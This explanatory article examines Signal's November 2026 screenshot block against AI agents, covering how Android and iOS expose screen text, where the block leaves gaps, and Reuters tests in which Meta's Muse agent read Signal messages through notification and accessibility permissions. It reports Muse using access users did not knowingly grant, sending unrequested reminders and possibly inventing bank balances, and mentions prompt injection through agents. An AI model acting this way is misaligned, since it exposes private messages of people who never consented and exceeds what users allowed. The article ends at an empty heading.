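# Why Signal's November 2026 screenshot block cannot fully stop AI agents from reading chats

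## What Signal announced, and the limits it stated

Signal is a free messaging app for phones and computers, made by the nonprofit Signal Technology Foundation. On 20 November 2026 it announced that its iPhone and Android apps would restrict screen capture, the copying of images or text from the display, to stop AI agents from reading chats that way. An AI agent is an AI system that gathers information and carries out tasks in apps and services for a user. Signal acknowledged in the announcement that the restriction is an incomplete remedy. How much agents can still read depends on where else on the phone a message's text appears. Signal's encryption does not change this, because the agents don't have to break it to read that text.

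### Where the encryption stops

Signal protects every chat with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in the conversation can decrypt it. Signal's servers relay the encrypted data but hold no key to it. In March 2026 Signal (2026) published a subpoena from a grand jury in Washington about 37 phone numbers. The grand jury requested only when each account was created and when it last connected, and Signal took this as a sign that investigators are learning how little data it has. Seven of the numbers had no account. Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it handed over what it had on the remaining six.

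The encryption also limits the damage if someone steals a key. The phones keep replacing their keys as a conversation goes on, and nobody can work backwards from a new key to an old one. Signal compares this to a ratchet, a gear that turns only one way. A spy who has recorded the encrypted traffic and then steals today's keys still cannot unlock last month's messages. Outside experts have reviewed the design for more than a decade, and DeepMind's AI helped check the code formally in November 2026, according to *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* (vpnlab.io editorial team, 2026).

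All of this protects the message while it travels and while it waits on a server. But a phone has to decrypt a message before showing it, and any software that can see the screen can then read the text. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (anoni.net community, 2026) points out that the operating system has access to the same picture as the user. An assistant that reads this picture doesn't need to break the encryption.

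### Built-in and third-party agents

A built-in agent comes with the operating system. Signal's announcement mainly concerns two of them: Siri AI, which Apple introduced with iOS 27 for the iPhone, and Google's Gemini on Android. Both can use what is on the screen to answer a question or carry out a request. Apple calls this Onscreen Awareness, and Google calls it screen context. This is only one of the ways the new features can read the contents of apps, according to Klosowski (2026) in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. The agents also do things in apps. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* that Gemini can already order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps.

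A third-party agent is one that the user installs, such as Meta's Muse, and it works through permissions the user grants. Gemini is built into Android but is a third-party agent on a Mac. On 19 November, the day before Signal's announcement, Google began rolling out features that let Gemini operate a Mac.

The company behind a built-in agent also makes the operating system, so it decides what tools an app like Signal has for keeping that agent out. A third-party agent gets only the access that the operating system offers to outside programs, but that can be a great deal if the user allows it. Signal's announcement, for example, followed reports that Muse had been able to read Signal messages, as Starks (2026) mentions in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*.

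### The path of one message

Suppose that Alice writes to Bob on Signal that a meeting has moved to six o'clock. Software other than Signal can meet the readable text at these points:

1. The screen. Alice's words are on her display while she types, before Signal has encrypted anything, and they appear on Bob's display when he opens the chat. An agent that captures the screen can read them at either end. If Alice has an assistant write or send the message for her, the assistant has the text even earlier. EFF describes such an arrangement for WhatsApp, which Android users can link to Gemini.

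2. Notifications. Signal encrypts the message, and on its way through the servers there is nothing to read. Even the push signal that wakes Bob's phone contains no text, only an instruction to fetch the message and decrypt it, according to anonymous commenters in a Hacker News thread that the user 01-_- started. But if Bob allows previews, Signal then gives the decrypted text to the operating system for display in a notification. Apple's AI features can summarise those notifications, as Activist Checklist's *Is Apple Intelligence reading my Signal messages?* explains, and an iPhone can pass them on to an Apple Watch that does not have Signal on it.

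3. Accessibility permissions. Blind and low-vision people use screen readers, programs that speak the screen or turn it into braille. To do this a program must be able to read and operate other apps, and operating systems have a permission for the purpose. An agent that gets the permission from Bob can read his chats in the same way.

4. Stored data. Signal keeps the conversation on Bob's phone so that he can scroll back through it. A barrier in the operating system, the sandbox, keeps one app from opening another app's private files. The operating system itself maintains this barrier, so a built-in agent's position depends on what its maker has allowed it.

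5. Other people's devices. Bob can lock down his own phone completely and the same text is still on Alice's, on any computer that either of them has linked to Signal, and, in a group, on the devices of every member. Signal's *Screen Security*, a help page, has an explicit warning that the setting prevents screenshots on the user's own device only.

The 20 November restriction applies to screen capture. It also has to be active on each device separately, so Bob can block screen capture only on his own devices.

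### The post of 20 November

Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker announced the block in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026). On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now prevents screenshots inside the app. On Android, it intervenes on versions where it can detect an AI assistant trying to read the Signal screen. Signal took a similar step in 2025 against Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen on Windows 11. Signal offers no such protection on the Mac for now. Users can turn the restriction off if they want to take screenshots.

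Signal blocks screenshots by default on the iPhone. On Android, it allows them until it detects an active assistant, then turns on Screen security, the setting that stops other software from capturing the app's windows. Much of the press missed this difference. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, wrote that Signal would by default stop people on either company's system from taking screenshots of messages. Starks also reported a default block on both, and the headline of Shanklin (2026), *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, makes no distinction. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, and Rudra (2026), in *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri From Reading*, describe the Android sequence correctly.

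Signal has a practical reason not to block screenshots permanently on Android. According to the anoni.net community, on many manufacturers' versions of Android, other than the one on Google's Pixel phones, Signal cannot reliably detect that a user has tried to take a screenshot once screenshots are off. A permanent block would therefore make screenshots fail without explanation. Klosowski writes that the protection is on by default and that users need only update the app. On Android, this is true of the detection but not yet of the block. An Android user who finds Screen security off cannot tell whether no assistant has ever tried to read a chat on the phone or one has tried and Signal failed to detect it.

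Whittaker calls the agents an existential threat to Signal. She argues that until now Signal could vouch for a conversation on its own, with open source code and a formally verified protocol that outsiders can inspect. Once an agent has captured a chat, the copy sits in whatever database or server the agent uses, where Signal can neither protect nor delete it. This affects everyone in the chat, including people who have never used an agent. In *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) also sees a problem too fundamental for the new safeguards to address.

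Whittaker had used the phrase a year earlier, when she made a second argument to Nolan (2025) in *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*. Agents draw on many sources of data to do complex tasks, she said, and if those sources include a user's Signal contacts and messages, attackers can get in through the agent. Nolan's example is prompt injection, in which a malicious website hides instructions that trick an AI system into doing harm, such as sending private data to a stranger. An attacker could use this to get messages from the agent without defeating Signal's own protections.

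The first of these arguments holds even if Apple and Google treat the captured text with great care, because users would still be relying on them to keep a promise that Signal used to keep by itself. The argument from attack depends more on facts about which agents can see Signal chats and how easily outsiders can steer them. Signal appears to mean "existential" fairly literally. In May 2025, it wrote in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that it would have to stop supporting any platform that was no longer a suitable foundation for private messaging.

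Whittaker's own post states the new block's limits. People who turn it off may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own. Even with the block on, agents might still get at the data by what she calls "more sneaky ways". The one she names is the filesystem, through which an agent could retrieve content already on the device.

### What Signal observed and what it fears

Whittaker sometimes describes what agents might do and sometimes what she says is already happening, so a reader judging the danger has to consider each statement separately. She first says Signal is restricting agents from "potentially capturing and storing" its users' data. A few paragraphs later, she writes that the data "is being captured, stored, and made accessible" to databases and servers. When she discusses the filesystem, she returns to what agents "could potentially" do.

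The built-in agents can read the screen when the feature is on, and Apple and Google advertise this ability. The anoni.net community notes that the matter concerns people who have turned on Siri AI or Gemini's screen context, and the people who chat with them. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) wrote in March that most agentic systems are designed to read and save everything on a user's screen. That claim therefore looks too broad, at least for phones.

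What happens to the text after capture is much less clear. Whittaker refers to "whatever local database or remote server" an agent is using at that moment, but doesn't specify where a given message goes or how long it stays there. Smalley paraphrased this as data reaching random databases and servers, though Whittaker didn't describe them as random. It matters to users whether an assistant reads a chat only to answer one question or saves it in a searchable archive, as Recall does. Whittaker presents access through the filesystem only as a possibility and gives no case in which an agent took Signal content that way.

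Some of this vagueness comes from Apple and Google. Whittaker complains of a "significant lack of documentation" about how the agents work, so Signal's developers spent considerable time over several months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS, trying to learn what happens when these systems access an app's data. She asks the operating system companies for better documentation and a way for developers to opt their apps out. When Smalley asked for comment, Apple did not immediately respond, and Google and Microsoft declined.

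The post does not include the findings of those months. Whittaker describes no test and shows no captured message. The anoni.net community consulted files from Signal's public source code, including a component of the Android app that watches for assistants, so the developers evidently found some sign of an active assistant that an app can detect. Signal has not said whether they also saw an agent read Signal's stored files, or looked for this and found nothing. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether screen capture is the main way agents get access to messages or just the one Signal could block.

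## What the screenshot block does on iPhone, Android, Windows and Mac

The screen is the only route to the messages that Signal can obstruct from inside its own app. It does this by marking its windows as off limits to capture, and how well that works depends on the operating system. Windows and Android have an official marker that works. Apple's support staff know of no such marker for the iPhone, and Signal has found no method it considers reliable on the Mac.

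### How an assistant reads the screen

An assistant can receive a screen as a picture, as text or as both. Android supplies both. The guide to the Assist API, the interface between assistants and other apps on a phone, describes the process on Android Developers, Google's documentation site for app makers. When the user holds down the Home button or speaks a key phrase, Android alerts the open app, which can add information of its own. A music app, for example, might add the name of the album. The assistant receives the on-screen text and the screenshot separately.

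Android takes the text from the window's elements, such as message bubbles and buttons, rather than from the screenshot. It goes through them one by one and copies their contents. *Fix issue #20655182*, an early change to this part of Android's source code by the Google engineer Hackborn, lists what the record of an element can hold: its text, its position and size, the description a screen reader would speak, and which text the user has selected. An assistant can use these records to quote a message exactly, without having to recognise letters in an image.

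The guide was written for Google Assistant, but Gemini's screen context seems to work similarly. Gemini has separate options for text from the screen and for screenshots, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. As of 29 November, the automatic reading worked only in English.

A developer can keep a window out of screenshots by setting a marker on it. On Android the marker is FLAG_SECURE, which Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* recommends for banking apps and password managers. Android then blocks screenshots of the window and does not show it on televisions or projectors. The app only sets the marker, and the operating system leaves the window out when it puts together a picture of the screen.

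Relying on this marker is slightly awkward when the agent is built in, because the agent's maker also wrote the code that honours it. Android can capture protected windows, and does so for the animation that plays when someone rotates the phone. According to a comment in the copy of Android's code published by the e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, the system doesn't keep those pictures. In most other cases, such as a screenshot for the assistant, it leaves protected windows out. There is no sign that Google makes an exception for Gemini, but if it did, Signal could do nothing about it from inside the app.

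### Windows 11 and Recall

Signal first used such a marker against an AI feature on Windows. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a kind of photographic memory for the computer that took a new picture of the screen every few seconds. Microsoft withdrew it after a public outcry, then brought it back a year later with changes. Signal judged that the new version still put chats at risk, and on 21 May 2025 it announced that its desktop app would turn on Screen security by default on Windows 11.

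Recall is a particular problem for disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a time the users choose. *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* explains that Recall extracts and keeps the text from its pictures, including the text of disappearing messages. If Alice sets a message to vanish after an hour and Bob reads it on a computer with Recall running, Bob's Recall archive still has it the next day.

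The marker Signal chose is meant for digital rights management (DRM), which film companies use to prevent copying. DRM is why screenshots of streamed films often come out black. Microsoft tells developers in its documentation that content marked this way "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". With Screen security on, a screenshot of the Windows desktop shows an empty rectangle where Signal's window should be.

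The marker blocks screenshots by a person who wants to save an address from a chat as well as those taken by Recall. Signal acknowledged that it may also stop some software for people with impaired vision, such as screen readers and magnifiers, from working properly. It therefore made the setting easy to find and turn off, though users must first see a warning and confirm. Before they do so, Signal's help page suggests switching Recall off or adding a filter that excludes Signal from it. The filter is clearly better for someone who depends on a magnifier, because it keeps Recall out without affecting other software.

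Signal complained that only users could set this filter. Microsoft gave app developers no equivalent, although it already kept private browser windows out of Recall by default. Signal called its use of the DRM marker "one weird trick" and said Microsoft had left it no other option.

The evidence is strongest for Signal's Windows block, because Microsoft has documented what the marker does to Recall. Describing the block's effect on the other two platforms takes more guesswork.

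### iPhone: Block Siri AI

On iPhones running iOS 27, Signal 8.37 adds a setting called Block Siri AI, which is on by default. As Rudra describes, it blocks screenshots and screen recordings inside the app and hides Signal's contents in the App Switcher, the row of previews that appears when the user moves between apps. An older setting, Hide Screen in App Switcher, already covered the preview with a blue screen and the Signal logo. Signal's developers added the new setting to the app's public code on 2 November, less than three weeks before the announcement.

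Anyone who tries to take a screenshot gets a message with several choices, including turning the block off for good or for ten minutes. *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* (Levytam, 2026) also mentions the ten-minute pause. The pause is sensible because people who turn off a protection to save one picture often forget to turn it back on.

How Signal blocks screenshots on iPhone is less clear. In *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an app maker asked for an approved way to keep private chats out of screenshots. An Apple support engineer replied that iOS had no public interface for preventing them. An app can detect a screenshot only after the image is in the photo library. It can also detect that a screen recording has started, but the recording may already include whatever was visible at that moment.

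Many apps get around this by putting an entire screen inside something that iOS treats as a password field, because iOS leaves those fields out of screenshots. The engineer would not endorse the method. Apple built the fields for typing passwords, their effect on screenshots is undocumented, and a software update could end it without notice.

The exchange is not about Signal, and Apple may have added a proper tool in iOS 27. If it hasn't, Signal presumably relies on the password-field trick or something like it. Apple could then accidentally break Block Siri AI in an update unrelated to Siri, and the setting would still appear on.

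Blocking screenshots may not be enough to keep Siri AI from reading a chat, because Onscreen Awareness does not work from pictures alone. Whittaker treats the block as the answer to agents that scan what is on the screen. However, Airship (2026), a company that sells marketing software to app makers, told its customers that the feature uses View Annotations, which are labels developers add to tell Siri what the elements on a screen are. Signal can decline to supply these labels. It is unclear whether Siri AI can also read unlabelled text, as an Android assistant can, because that depends on Apple's documentation, which Whittaker complains is lacking.

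Asking Siri AI what an open Signal chat says, first with the block on and then with it off, would be a simple and informative test. Signal's developers have very likely done this. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) found no independent testing of what Apple's and Google's agents store from Signal. For now, the claim that Block Siri AI keeps Siri out rests on Signal's word. That is decent evidence, since Signal spent months investigating the matter, but it doesn't show how large any remaining gap is.

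### Android: why Signal waits for an assistant

Android users have long been able to turn on screen security themselves. Since version 8.35.1, the setting also turns on automatically when an assistant triggers it. After that, nobody can take a screenshot anywhere in the app until the user turns the setting off.

Signal did not turn the block on for everyone because, on many phones other than Google's Pixels, blocked screenshots would fail without explanation. Android's documentation partly explains why. Since Android 14, an app can ask the system to notify it whenever someone captures one of its screens, but according to Android Developers' *ScreenCaptureCallback*, the notification does not arrive if the window has FLAG_SECURE set. Signal therefore stops receiving these notifications once it blocks screenshots. The documentation makes no exception for Pixels, so if Signal can detect blocked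 attempts there, it must be doing so in some other way. On the iPhone, the alert comes too late to prevent a screenshot but may still let Signal show an explanation, which would account for the message that iPhone users see.

The reason is a real one, but it is about convenience, and Signal accepted a similar annoyance on Windows. A notice after the update could have told Android users that screenshots were now off and where to turn them on again. Some would have forgotten the notice by the time they needed a screenshot, and some of those might have thought the app was broken. But the present design leaves some users with no protection, because their chats stay open to any assistant that Signal fails to notice.

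### How Signal can notice an assistant

Signal's code watches for assistants in a file named AssistantScreenSecurityObserver.kt. The anoni.net community, which consulted the file, reports what it does but not which of Android's interfaces it uses. A likely candidate is the listener described in Android Developers' *Application.OnProvideAssistDataListener*, which Android calls when the user is requesting help from the assistant. Google meant it for apps that have information to give the assistant, such as a music app with details of an album, but an app can also provide nothing and use the call only to detect the request.

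FLAG_SECURE does not stop Android from calling an app for information, and an app with a protected window can still provide it. The protection therefore depends on Signal leaving the reply empty, which is entirely within its control.

Suppose Bob has a chat open with Screen security off and, for the first time, asks Gemini about something on the screen. Android calls the app-wide listener, then two functions belonging to the open screen. If Signal sets FLAG_SECURE during the first call, what Gemini receives depends on how far Android has already got in handling the request.

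The text is probably safe. In Hackborn's code, Android checks for the marker when it starts to copy a window's contents, so a marker that arrives before then withholds the messages. The system probably waits for the listener before it starts copying, because the listener exists to help assemble the package that the assistant will get, though Android's guide doesn't state this explicitly.

Signal's block is less certain to stop the screenshot, which reaches the assistant through a separate call, and the guide gives no timing for it. If Android takes the screenshot before the marker takes effect, Gemini gets one image of whatever Bob had open. Whittaker writes that Signal is blocking capture when assistants attempt it, which suggests that even the first attempt fails. The anoni.net community's account of the code does not establish whether the screenshot or the marker comes first. One image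 reveals much less than an archive like Recall's, but it could show the most sensitive chat on the phone. To avoid this risk, a user can turn on Screen security in advance, since the automatic switch operates the same setting.

### What a protected window withholds

When Screen security is on, an assistant that uses the Assist API gets neither the screen's text nor its image. Blocking only the image would be nearly useless on Android, because the text is sent separately and is easier to use.

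There is good evidence that Android withholds the text in a protected window from the assistant. According to the guide, Android passes the information it has collected to the assistant unless the current window is marked secure. In Hackborn's code, Android records the protected window's outermost container, notes that the rest is blocked and stops before it reaches any of the elements inside. Hackborn explains in a code comment that a window that blocks screenshots should not have its contents copied out as text either. The change is from the early days of the interface and Google has surely rewritten parts of the code since, but the guide still describes the same result.

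According to the comment about screen rotation, Android omits protected windows from the assistant's screenshot. Lee's later change, *SurfaceView reports setSecure in AssistStructure*, is consistent with this. It lets assistants find out which regions of a screenshot will be blank, so they can allow for the gap.

Android has no switch that sets the marker for a whole app, so developers have to set it on each window, including the small dialogs that open on top of a chat. Forgetting it on one dialog would expose only that dialog.

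Hackborn's change also helps explain why Signal has to block its users' own screenshots. The draft interface had a separate marker that let developers hide a single element from assistants. Hackborn removed it and used FLAG_SECURE instead, so that apps that already blocked screenshots would be protected without any changes. That was reasonable when assistants looked at the screen only occasionally, but it means an Android developer who wants to keep text from an assistant must also stop the user from taking screenshots. The marker alone would not have solved Signal's problem, because it applied to the text and not to the image of the screen.

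Android can block the assistant alone in at least one case. A user can put apps in the private space, an area of the phone that keeps them apart from the rest. Mak's *Do not pass assist data and screenshot to VIS* describes a change that makes Android check whether any window on the display belongs to an app in that space. If one does, the assistant gets no text and no screenshot. The check depends on where the app is installed, not on whether it forbids screenshots. The user, rather than the app's developer, therefore decides whether an app gets this protection.

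### What an undetected assistant gets

If Signal doesn't detect an assistant, Screen security stays off and the assistant gets all the text on the screen and an image of the screen. Android provides both by default, without any work by the open app's developer.

Whittaker and Rudra both indicate that some Android phones go without the protection, but neither lists which, so it is hard to say how many phones this affects. This limitation is separate from the one about screenshots. On a Samsung phone, for example, Signal might be unable to detect a failed screenshot but still be able to detect Gemini.

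Android's contextual search, a separate function for looking up something on the display, may also read the screen without triggering Signal's protection. In the e Foundation's copy of the code, the system takes a screenshot for this search and passes it on with a note of whether it encountered a protected window. That note suggests that FLAG_SECURE applies here too, if it is already on. Android's guide covers only the Home button and the key phrase, so it doesn't make clear whether a contextual search triggers the same listener as an ordinary request. If it doesn't, someone who uses only contextual search could do so indefinitely without the protection turning on.

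Third-party agents with the accessibility permission don't use the Assist API, so an alarm on that API shouldn't go off when they read a chat.

### The prompt and the 90 days

When Screen security comes on automatically, Signal shows a prompt that lets the user turn it off. If they do, the prompt will not return for 90 days, according to the anoni.net community's reading of the code. Signal evidently doesn't want to keep asking frequent Gemini users who have already decided.

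This description could mean two things. Signal may leave Screen security off for the whole 90 days, so that one tap exposes the user's chats to every assistant request in that time. Or Signal may keep reacting to assistants but stop showing the prompt. The first reading seems more likely, because under the second, screenshots would start to fail without explanation, which Signal set out to avoid. If the first is right, the prompt is a much bigger decision than the ten-minute pause on the iPhone, and people will often make it in a hurry because they have just asked an assistant for help and want the answer.

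The people Bob chats with have no control over this. If he dismisses the prompt in September, Gemini may still be able to read the messages Alice sends him in November.

### Mac: no block

The anoni.net community reports that Signal leaves the Mac unprotected because it has found no macOS interface that reliably prevents screenshots. macOS gives apps some protection against continuous screen recording, but most agents work from single screenshots, and one is enough to answer a question about a chat.

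Whittaker, with a different emphasis, includes the Mac among the cases where an app could restrict AI access only with "drastic compromises to the core user experience". The two explanations can both be true if some method would work but make the app unpleasant to use. Neither includes an example of such a method.

For now, Signal's only advice to Mac users is to add Signal to Excluded Apps, an Apple setting that Klosowski (2026) describes in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. The setting applies to Apple's own features, so it doesn't affect Muse, which can take screenshots on a Mac, or any other program the user has allowed to take them.

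The gap on the Mac also affects iPhone owners, since many of them link a Mac to their Signal account. Block Siri AI may be working on the phone while the same conversation is open and unprotected on the Mac. Anyone who relies on the iPhone setting for a sensitive chat would be safer reading that chat only on the phone.

### When people need a screenshot

One of the more serious legitimate uses of screenshots is keeping evidence. Someone who receives threats over Signal may need to show them to the police, an employer or a court. If the sender set the messages to disappear, the recipient may have only minutes to save them.

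On an iPhone, the block delays someone who wants to take a screenshot by a few seconds. When their first attempt brings up Signal's message, they choose to pause the block for ten minutes and then try again. Siri AI can read their chats during the pause, but most people in that position would gladly accept that risk.

People who want to screenshot a disappearing message have a harder time on Android. If they have never opened an assistant inside Signal, Screen security is probably off and the screenshot works. If they once asked Gemini something there and left the setting on, the screenshot fails, and on many phones Signal can't display an explanation. They have to work out that a setting is responsible, perhaps months after it changed, and find it before the message disappears. Signal avoided this problem for most Android users by not turning the block on for everyone, but it remains for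 those whose phones detected an assistant.

FLAG_SECURE also keeps Signal off televisions and projectors, so a person with poor eyesight who reads by mirroring a phone to a large display won't see Signal's windows there. Turning off Screen security brings them back but exposes the chats to assistants again.

On Windows, the user has to confirm a warning before a screenshot works. On a Mac, screenshots work without this step. Photographing the screen with another phone gets around the block on every system and is often the quickest way to save a message that is about to disappear.

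## Notifications and accessibility permissions: the tests with Meta's Muse

The best evidence of an AI agent reading Signal messages comes from tests of Meta's Muse, a third-party agent. On 18 November 2026, two days before Signal announced its block, Reuters reported that Muse had retrieved the text of Signal messages on an Android phone and on a Mac. It read them from notifications on the phone and used the accessibility permission together with screenshots on the Mac. Signal's block would not have changed either result, because it doesn't cover notifications and doesn't exist on the Mac.

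### Who can read notifications

Android's notification access permission lets one app read the notifications of others. A smartwatch app, for instance, needs it to show messages on the wrist. The user grants it with a switch in Android's settings. An ordinary app can ask for the permission and open the right settings page, but it can't turn the switch on by itself.

Once the switch is on, Android gives the app a copy of each notification as it arrives, including the name of the app that posted it, a title and the text. For a Signal message with previews on, the copy includes the sender's name and the message. The permission also lets the app dismiss notifications and use the buttons on them, such as the reply button. It covers every app that sends notifications, except any that the user excludes, which recent versions of Android allow.

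Few tasks need access this broad. Someone who let an agent see delivery notifications to keep track of parcels would also give it private messages. Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026) warns that a permission requested for one activity may expose information from another, and recommends checking notification access as well as the list of connected accounts.

### How a preview reaches an agent

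Suppose Bob has turned on notification previews in Signal and given Muse notification access on his Android phone. The phone is locked and in his pocket when Alice messages him that the meeting has moved to six o'clock.

1. Signal decrypts the message, puts Alice's name and her sentence into a notification and gives it to Android to display.
2. Android displays the notification and gives Muse a copy.
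3. Muse can now use the sentence, for example to remind Bob that Alice is waiting for an answer.

Bob hasn't opened the chat or even unlocked the phone. If he swipes the notification away, Muse still has its copy. Android's option to hide message text on the lock screen doesn't help, because it changes only what the lock screen displays. While Muse has access, it can read the sentence unless Signal leaves it out of the notification, which Signal does if Bob turns off previews in the Signal app.

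The screenshot block has no effect on any of these steps. FLAG_SECURE protects only Signal's own windows, none of which is open here, and the notification appears in a part of the display that Android controls. Signal's detector for assistants isn't triggered either, because no assistant has requested the contents of the screen.

Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). To write its reminder, it very likely needs to send Alice's sentence, or something derived from it, from Bob's phone to Meta's servers. Klosowski worries more generally that, because many AI features need cloud processing, the contents of a secure messaging app may leave a device without the user's knowledge. Nobody has published a trace of what Muse sends, or said how long Meta keeps it.

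### What stays in a notification, and what never enters it

A criminal case shows that a notification's copy of a Signal message can outlast the message in the app. *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database* (Schneier, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that the FBI recovered Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been removed. The phone had saved copies in its push notification database. iOS stores message text there if previews are on, as Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) explains.

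The case shows that deleting a message in Signal, or deleting Signal itself, may leave the text of its notification on the phone. It is not evidence that AI agents can open that database, because the investigators had physical access to the phone and used specialised software. But if an agent has already copied the preview of a disappearing message, it may still have that text after the message disappears.

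The FBI recovered only incoming messages. An agent that relies on notifications has much the same limitation, because Bob's phone doesn't notify him about messages he sends. Muse would see that Alice had moved the meeting but wouldn't normally see Bob's answer. It also wouldn't get the chat's older history. Signal posts no notification for messages that arrive while Bob has the chat open, so Muse would miss those too.

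In a group, incoming messages are most of the conversation. If one member of a group of twenty gives an agent notification access and has message previews on, the agent can read what the other nineteen write from then on. The nineteen cannot tell from within Signal that this is happening.

### What the accessibility permission adds

An agent with the accessibility permission can get much more than one with notification access, which has to wait for new messages to arrive. The accessibility permission lets an agent read the text in other apps' windows, click and type. If Bob has linked his Mac to Signal and given an agent this permission there, the agent could in principle bring Signal to the front, choose his chat with Alice and scroll back through it. It would see both sides of the conversation, including messages from long before he installed the agent.

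An agent can read a chat without a picture of the screen, because apps describe their windows to assistive software as text and an agent can use the same description. On Android, screen readers work inside windows with FLAG_SECURE set, because otherwise blind people could not use the banking apps for which Google recommends the flag. An agent with the accessibility permission can generally read those windows too. Signal can't hide its text from every program with that permission without shutting out people who depend on assistive software.

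On a Mac, the user grants the accessibility permission in the system settings. Taking pictures of other apps' windows requires a separate screen recording permission, and Muse asks for both. According to Meta's description in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), the user clicks to allow both permissions, then has to confirm the choice on a settings screen.

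### The reminder to answer a sister

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. It answers email, books appointments and buys things. Users link it to other services with a tool called Connector, and Meta has assured them they have full control over which apps they connect.

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about things Muse had done unasked. Many came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse. One employee had Muse on her personal phone, and it surprised her by reminding her to answer a Signal message from her sister. She called this an extreme privacy violation and wrote, "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps". She also did not remember Muse asking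 her about access.

A colleague replied with a likely explanation. Muse had also surprised him with chats about apps he hadn't connected, and he had discovered that on Android phones it had permission by default to read push notifications. If so, Muse could have seen the sister's message without being connected to Signal. This explanation works only if the woman's phone ran Android, and Paul doesn't say what kind she had.

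Muse may have made the reminder up, as it may have done with messages described in several of the other posts. In a chat about fishing weather, Muse told one employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never shared his bank account with it. Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, false statements that an AI model makes up. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response.

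Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were invented or belonged to other people. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but the only explanation Ma gives for them comes from Meta. Those messages do little to explain the Signal reminder, because the employee treated the message from her sister as real and Meta's spokesperson discussed the Signal case in terms of notification access, not hallucination. The prompts may still explain the reminder's timing, since an agent that has to find something to say between sessions and can see an unanswered message could easily produce a reminder nobody asked for.

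### What happened on each system

Reuters described the employee's experience to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's impact on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access she had reported. Testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text through its permission to read push notifications, as the Meta employees had described, and did not use Connector. Muse got this permission during its initial setup, so a user who checked only the list of connected apps would not have learned that Muse could read Signal messages.

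Muse also bypassed Connector on an Apple laptop by combining the Mac's accessibility and screenshot tools. Paul doesn't report what Muse used each tool for. It may have used the accessibility permission to find and open the chat, then read the messages from a screenshot. It could also have used screenshots to navigate and taken the text directly through the accessibility permission.

Constantin writes that the same requests failed on an iPhone. They probably failed because Apple has traditionally not let ordinary iPhone apps read other apps' notifications or operate other apps. This restriction doesn't apply to Apple's own software, so the result isn't evidence about what Siri AI can do.

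The Mac result may already be out of date. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use. The change came after a columnist for Inc. Magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in Apple's Messages app. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple said the update restricted the accessibility route and added permissions aimed at agents. *Самый защищённый мессенджер не спас от ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the investigation, also describes the change. None of these accounts includes a repeat of the Signal test on the updated system.

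### Did users agree to this?

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that the examples were "isolated incidents". He said Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Meta told Ma that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that the permission exists for apps in general, not just for Muse.

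The reply's claim of "isolated incidents" is unconvincing for Signal, though it may well be true of invented bank balances. Notification access lets an app read notifications, so an agent that can read them on one Android phone can do the same on any other with similar settings. Reuters concluded from its tests that the problem was ongoing and could affect other people.

Meta's claim about permissions is better supported. An ordinary Android app can't give itself notification access, so the employee most likely approved it at some point, perhaps while tapping through the setup screens. She could still have been sincere when she wrote that she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. A request to read notifications doesn't look like a request to read Signal, especially when Muse has a separate tool for connecting apps.

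The colleague's claim that access was on by default is harder to reconcile with Meta's reply. He may have meant that the setup asks everyone for the permission and makes it easy to accept, or his copy of Muse may have come with access turned on. Meta told Ma that employees have versions with some functions the public doesn't get. Paul writes that in the tests Muse used permissions granted during its initial setup, which fits the first explanation better. Anyone with a newly reset Android phone could settle the question by installing the public version and recording each screen.

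The sister had not agreed to anything, and as far as she knew, she was writing to one person on Signal. Meta owns WhatsApp, which competes with Signal, and some people use Signal because they don't want Meta to handle their messages. Roberts's answer about explicit permissions doesn't address people in her position.

Meta also says it isolates each user's agent in its own virtual machine. That may keep one customer's data away from another's agent, but it doesn't limit what an agent takes from its own user's phone. Antipov reports that in early November Meta disclosed vulnerabilities that had made it possible to obtain chats and access tokens, which work somewhat like passwords, from employees who were testing Muse. A similar flaw could expose any Signal messages Muse has copied, even if Signal itself has no weakness.

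### How much the tests prove

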